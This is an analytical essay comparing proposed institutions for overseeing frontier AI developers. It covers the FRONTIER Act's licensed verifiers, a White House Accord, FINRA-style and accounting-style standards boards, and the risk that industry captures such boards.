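The Accord creates no new body and gives no seats to civil society. Each company hires its own auditor. The auditors have no common public standard to apply, although the signatories plan to meet regularly to write one. The government can still pressure the companies privately, but no law requires it to explain what it asked for.

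### Licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, would divide the work differently by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it faces the same January deadline as the CAISI bill.

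The Commerce Secretary would appoint an under secretary of commerce, who would grant the licences. The developer would have to show the verifier its unredacted records and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy and explain the redactions.

This would remove the government's power, which it has used at CAISI, to stop a report by telling its own staff not to publish it. The developer would have to publish the verifier's report instead. Developers might redact too much, but the under secretary could review redactions at the request of law enforcement officials.

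The government's hold over the verifiers would come from licensing. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it misled the government, lost its independence from the AI industry, approved models whose risks turned out to be inadequately controlled, or used obsolete methods. Most of these grounds are sensible, but "obsolete" leaves room for judgement, and a verifier that lost its licence would lose its business under the act. The licensing test covers independence from the industry but not from the government. However, officials would have to threaten several organisations to silence the verifiers, whereas at CAISI they would only have to replace the head.

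Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competition between verifiers and the threat of losing a licence would keep their methods up to date and their work honest. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient one might attract more clients, and disasters would seldom reveal its mistakes. If it had three clients, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a disaster that revealed them, there would be an 86 percent chance of no such disaster in five years. The bill partly addresses this by letting the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time.

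A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court.

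Anthropic has drafted a bill that would restrict the government further. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge, and other federal agencies could not suspend one at all. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in after June, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

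| Design | Appointments | Money | Agenda | Publication | Changing or closing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Member firms elect some governors and the board chooses the others | Compulsory fees from member firms | FINRA, with SEC approval for most rules | FINRA | Congress, or the SEC by revoking its registration |
| Hassabis's standards body | Undecided | Mostly industry | The body, working with federal agencies | Undecided | Undecided |
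| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably the three founding companies at first | Undecided, but probably the companies | Probably the companies at first | Undecided | The companies |
| White House Accord | Each company chooses its auditor and board committee | Each company | The six companies, under pressure from the White House | Each company | Any company could withdraw |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Developers hire verifiers that the under secretary has licensed | Developers | The verifier, within minimum federal requirements | Developers must publish redacted reports | The under secretary can revoke a licence; Congress can repeal the act |

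### The case for government control

The main argument for letting a government choose its own advisers is that it is accountable to voters. The same argument favours keeping AI standards and safety work under government, because nobody elects the board of a private authority. Australia plans to rely on this accountability. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government announced it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI, with a new regulator to enforce them and "significant penalties" for companies that break them. Parliament will be able to debate and amend the law.

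The weakness of this argument is that voters judge a government on many issues at once and may never hear why officials acted, as with the halt to CAISI's reports. Elected officials are accountable for AI policy only if they have to explain it. The FRONTIER Act would require an explanation when the Commerce Secretary suspends a model.

Government can also force a company to cooperate. FINRA has power over brokers because Congress made membership compulsory. If the planned authority expelled Google, Google could keep selling its models. Voluntary access has achieved a good deal. Several developers have let outsiders test models before release, and Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. But a company is most likely to refuse access when it has the most to hide, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI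 Regulator* points out that companies usually decide on access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements.

This is the hardest claim to answer, but it shows that the state must pass a law, not that officials must run the tests. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would compel developers to open their records to private verifiers.

The need for secrecy is another argument for government control. The council's article, whose authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, notes that FINRA's inspections never produce information that is a national security asset. Tests of frontier models will produce such information, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* cites the government's secure computers and its knowledge of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats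 as reasons for a federal role.

Private organisations can also handle classified work. Contractors run almost all of the US National Laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. But the government decides who gets and keeps a security clearance, so a private testing body that did classified work would depend on officials even if it had its own income and board.

Closeness to government also brings attention and resources. Britain's institute can now advise the prime minister directly. The Accord brought Meta and Nvidia together with companies whose standards body Meta had refused to support, and two months later all six had agreed to deadlines. A private authority could hardly have managed that. But companies can also use their own closeness to government, as Zuckerberg and Huang seem to have done with the draft order.

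Industry may dominate a private body even more than it dominates standards committees. Three companies are planning the authority, considering who should run it and deciding how it will certify the auditors who inspect those companies. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because the companies they rated paid them.

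Competition law is a related problem. Customers may sue rival companies for acting as a cartel if the companies agree to slow down or set common conditions for selling a product, and some customers have already sued AI companies over statements about slowing development. American courts have protected some agreements among stock exchanges because the SEC supervised them. An authority with no government supervisor would have a weaker defence, and the threat of lawsuits could discourage it from setting strict standards.

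Government supervision reduces the industry's influence only if the supervisor is itself independent of the industry. The council's article proposes a more direct remedy, separating the work by funding source. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral, non-industry money would fund the people who decide what counts as safe. If neutral funding can be found, this would work better than a public majority on a board that depends entirely on company fees.

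### Gadinis's independent standards board

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that both a federal regulator and a FINRA for AI would put the president in charge. The article begins with a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Gadinis argues that the president has been able to dismiss the head of any new agency since the *Slaughter* decision. The Treasury's plan for a self-regulatory body would have the same weakness because the body would report to a Treasury official.

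He proposes to copy the accounting model instead. Professional bodies set up an international committee for accounting standards in 1973. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it became more independent, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation that the firms did not control. In 2009 a group of regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained only a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards. For AI, a similar board would write requirements for frontier developers, and independent auditors would check that the developers met them.

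This arrangement gives government a limited, visible role and keeps it out of individual decisions. It also does not rely on companies' good intentions. Gadinis cites OpenAI's non-profit board, which the company created to check its chief executive and which collapsed when it tried to do so.

But the accounting boards depend on governments more than his argument suggests. Their standards matter because regulators require companies to use them, and in two cases governments used that requirement as leverage without dismissing anybody. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the European Commission threatened to change the international rules for European banks. The international board quickly let banks reclassify some assets and avoid reporting losses on them, without its usual public consultation. The American accounting board relaxed a similar rule in April 2009, three weeks after members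 of Congress demanded it at a hearing.

Private auditors are even less independent, because the companies they audit pay them. That is why the United States has the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies. An AI standards board would probably need a body to inspect auditors too, and that body would need legal powers. In the United States, those powers would again expose its members to dismissal by the president.

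Pace is another difficulty, because the accounting boards often take years to finish a standard and Hassabis wants to update AI tests about once a quarter. A board could write lasting requirements, such as a duty to test for hacking ability before release, and let the testers choose the tests. Developers would then have less warning of the exact tests, and a government would have fewer details in the board's standards to dispute.

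Despite these weaknesses, Gadinis's plan protects the people who write the rules better than the other designs do. A government that wanted to change the rules would have to publicly threaten to stop recognising the standards or persuade other regulators to join a veto. It couldn't simply replace the head, as it can at CAISI. The plan is much weaker on enforcement, and a government would still have to require developers to follow the standards.

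### Whether public members limit capture

Hassabis's independent majority and FINRA's public governors both rest on the idea that members from outside an industry will keep its money from controlling a body. There is little evidence on whether this works. No study seems to measure whether FINRA's public governors make it stricter. Such a study would be difficult because all of FINRA's member firms answer to the same board, so there is no comparison group, and the SEC also supervises FINRA.

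In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor, a brokers' association, had failed to police its own dealers. The association settled and agreed to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry.

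The SEC evidently thought that outsiders would help. But the association also agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years, so nobody can say which change made the difference. Outsiders with no seat on the board also uncovered the problem, which they could do because dealers' price quotes were available to researchers. Researchers often can't get the results of AI tests.

Public governors did not prevent later failures. A 2009 review by FINRA's board found that examiners had missed warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. This failure looks more like poor inspection than capture, and a board of outsiders who meet a few times a year may do little to prevent either.

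A board can also lose its public majority over time. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest after they join. In AI this could happen quickly, since developers hire, fund or consult many of the leading experts. Suppose a board has nine members, five of them independent, and each independent member has a 10 percent chance a year of acquiring a tie to a developer. The chance that at least one does so within three years, ending the independent majority, is 79 percent.

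With seven independent members instead of five, the chance of losing the majority within three years falls to 29 percent. Requiring members to report any new tie and give up their seats would help more. The board should not then choose the replacement itself, as FINRA's board does. Universities, consumer groups and unions could nominate candidates, and a group of regulators from several countries could have a veto, as in accounting.
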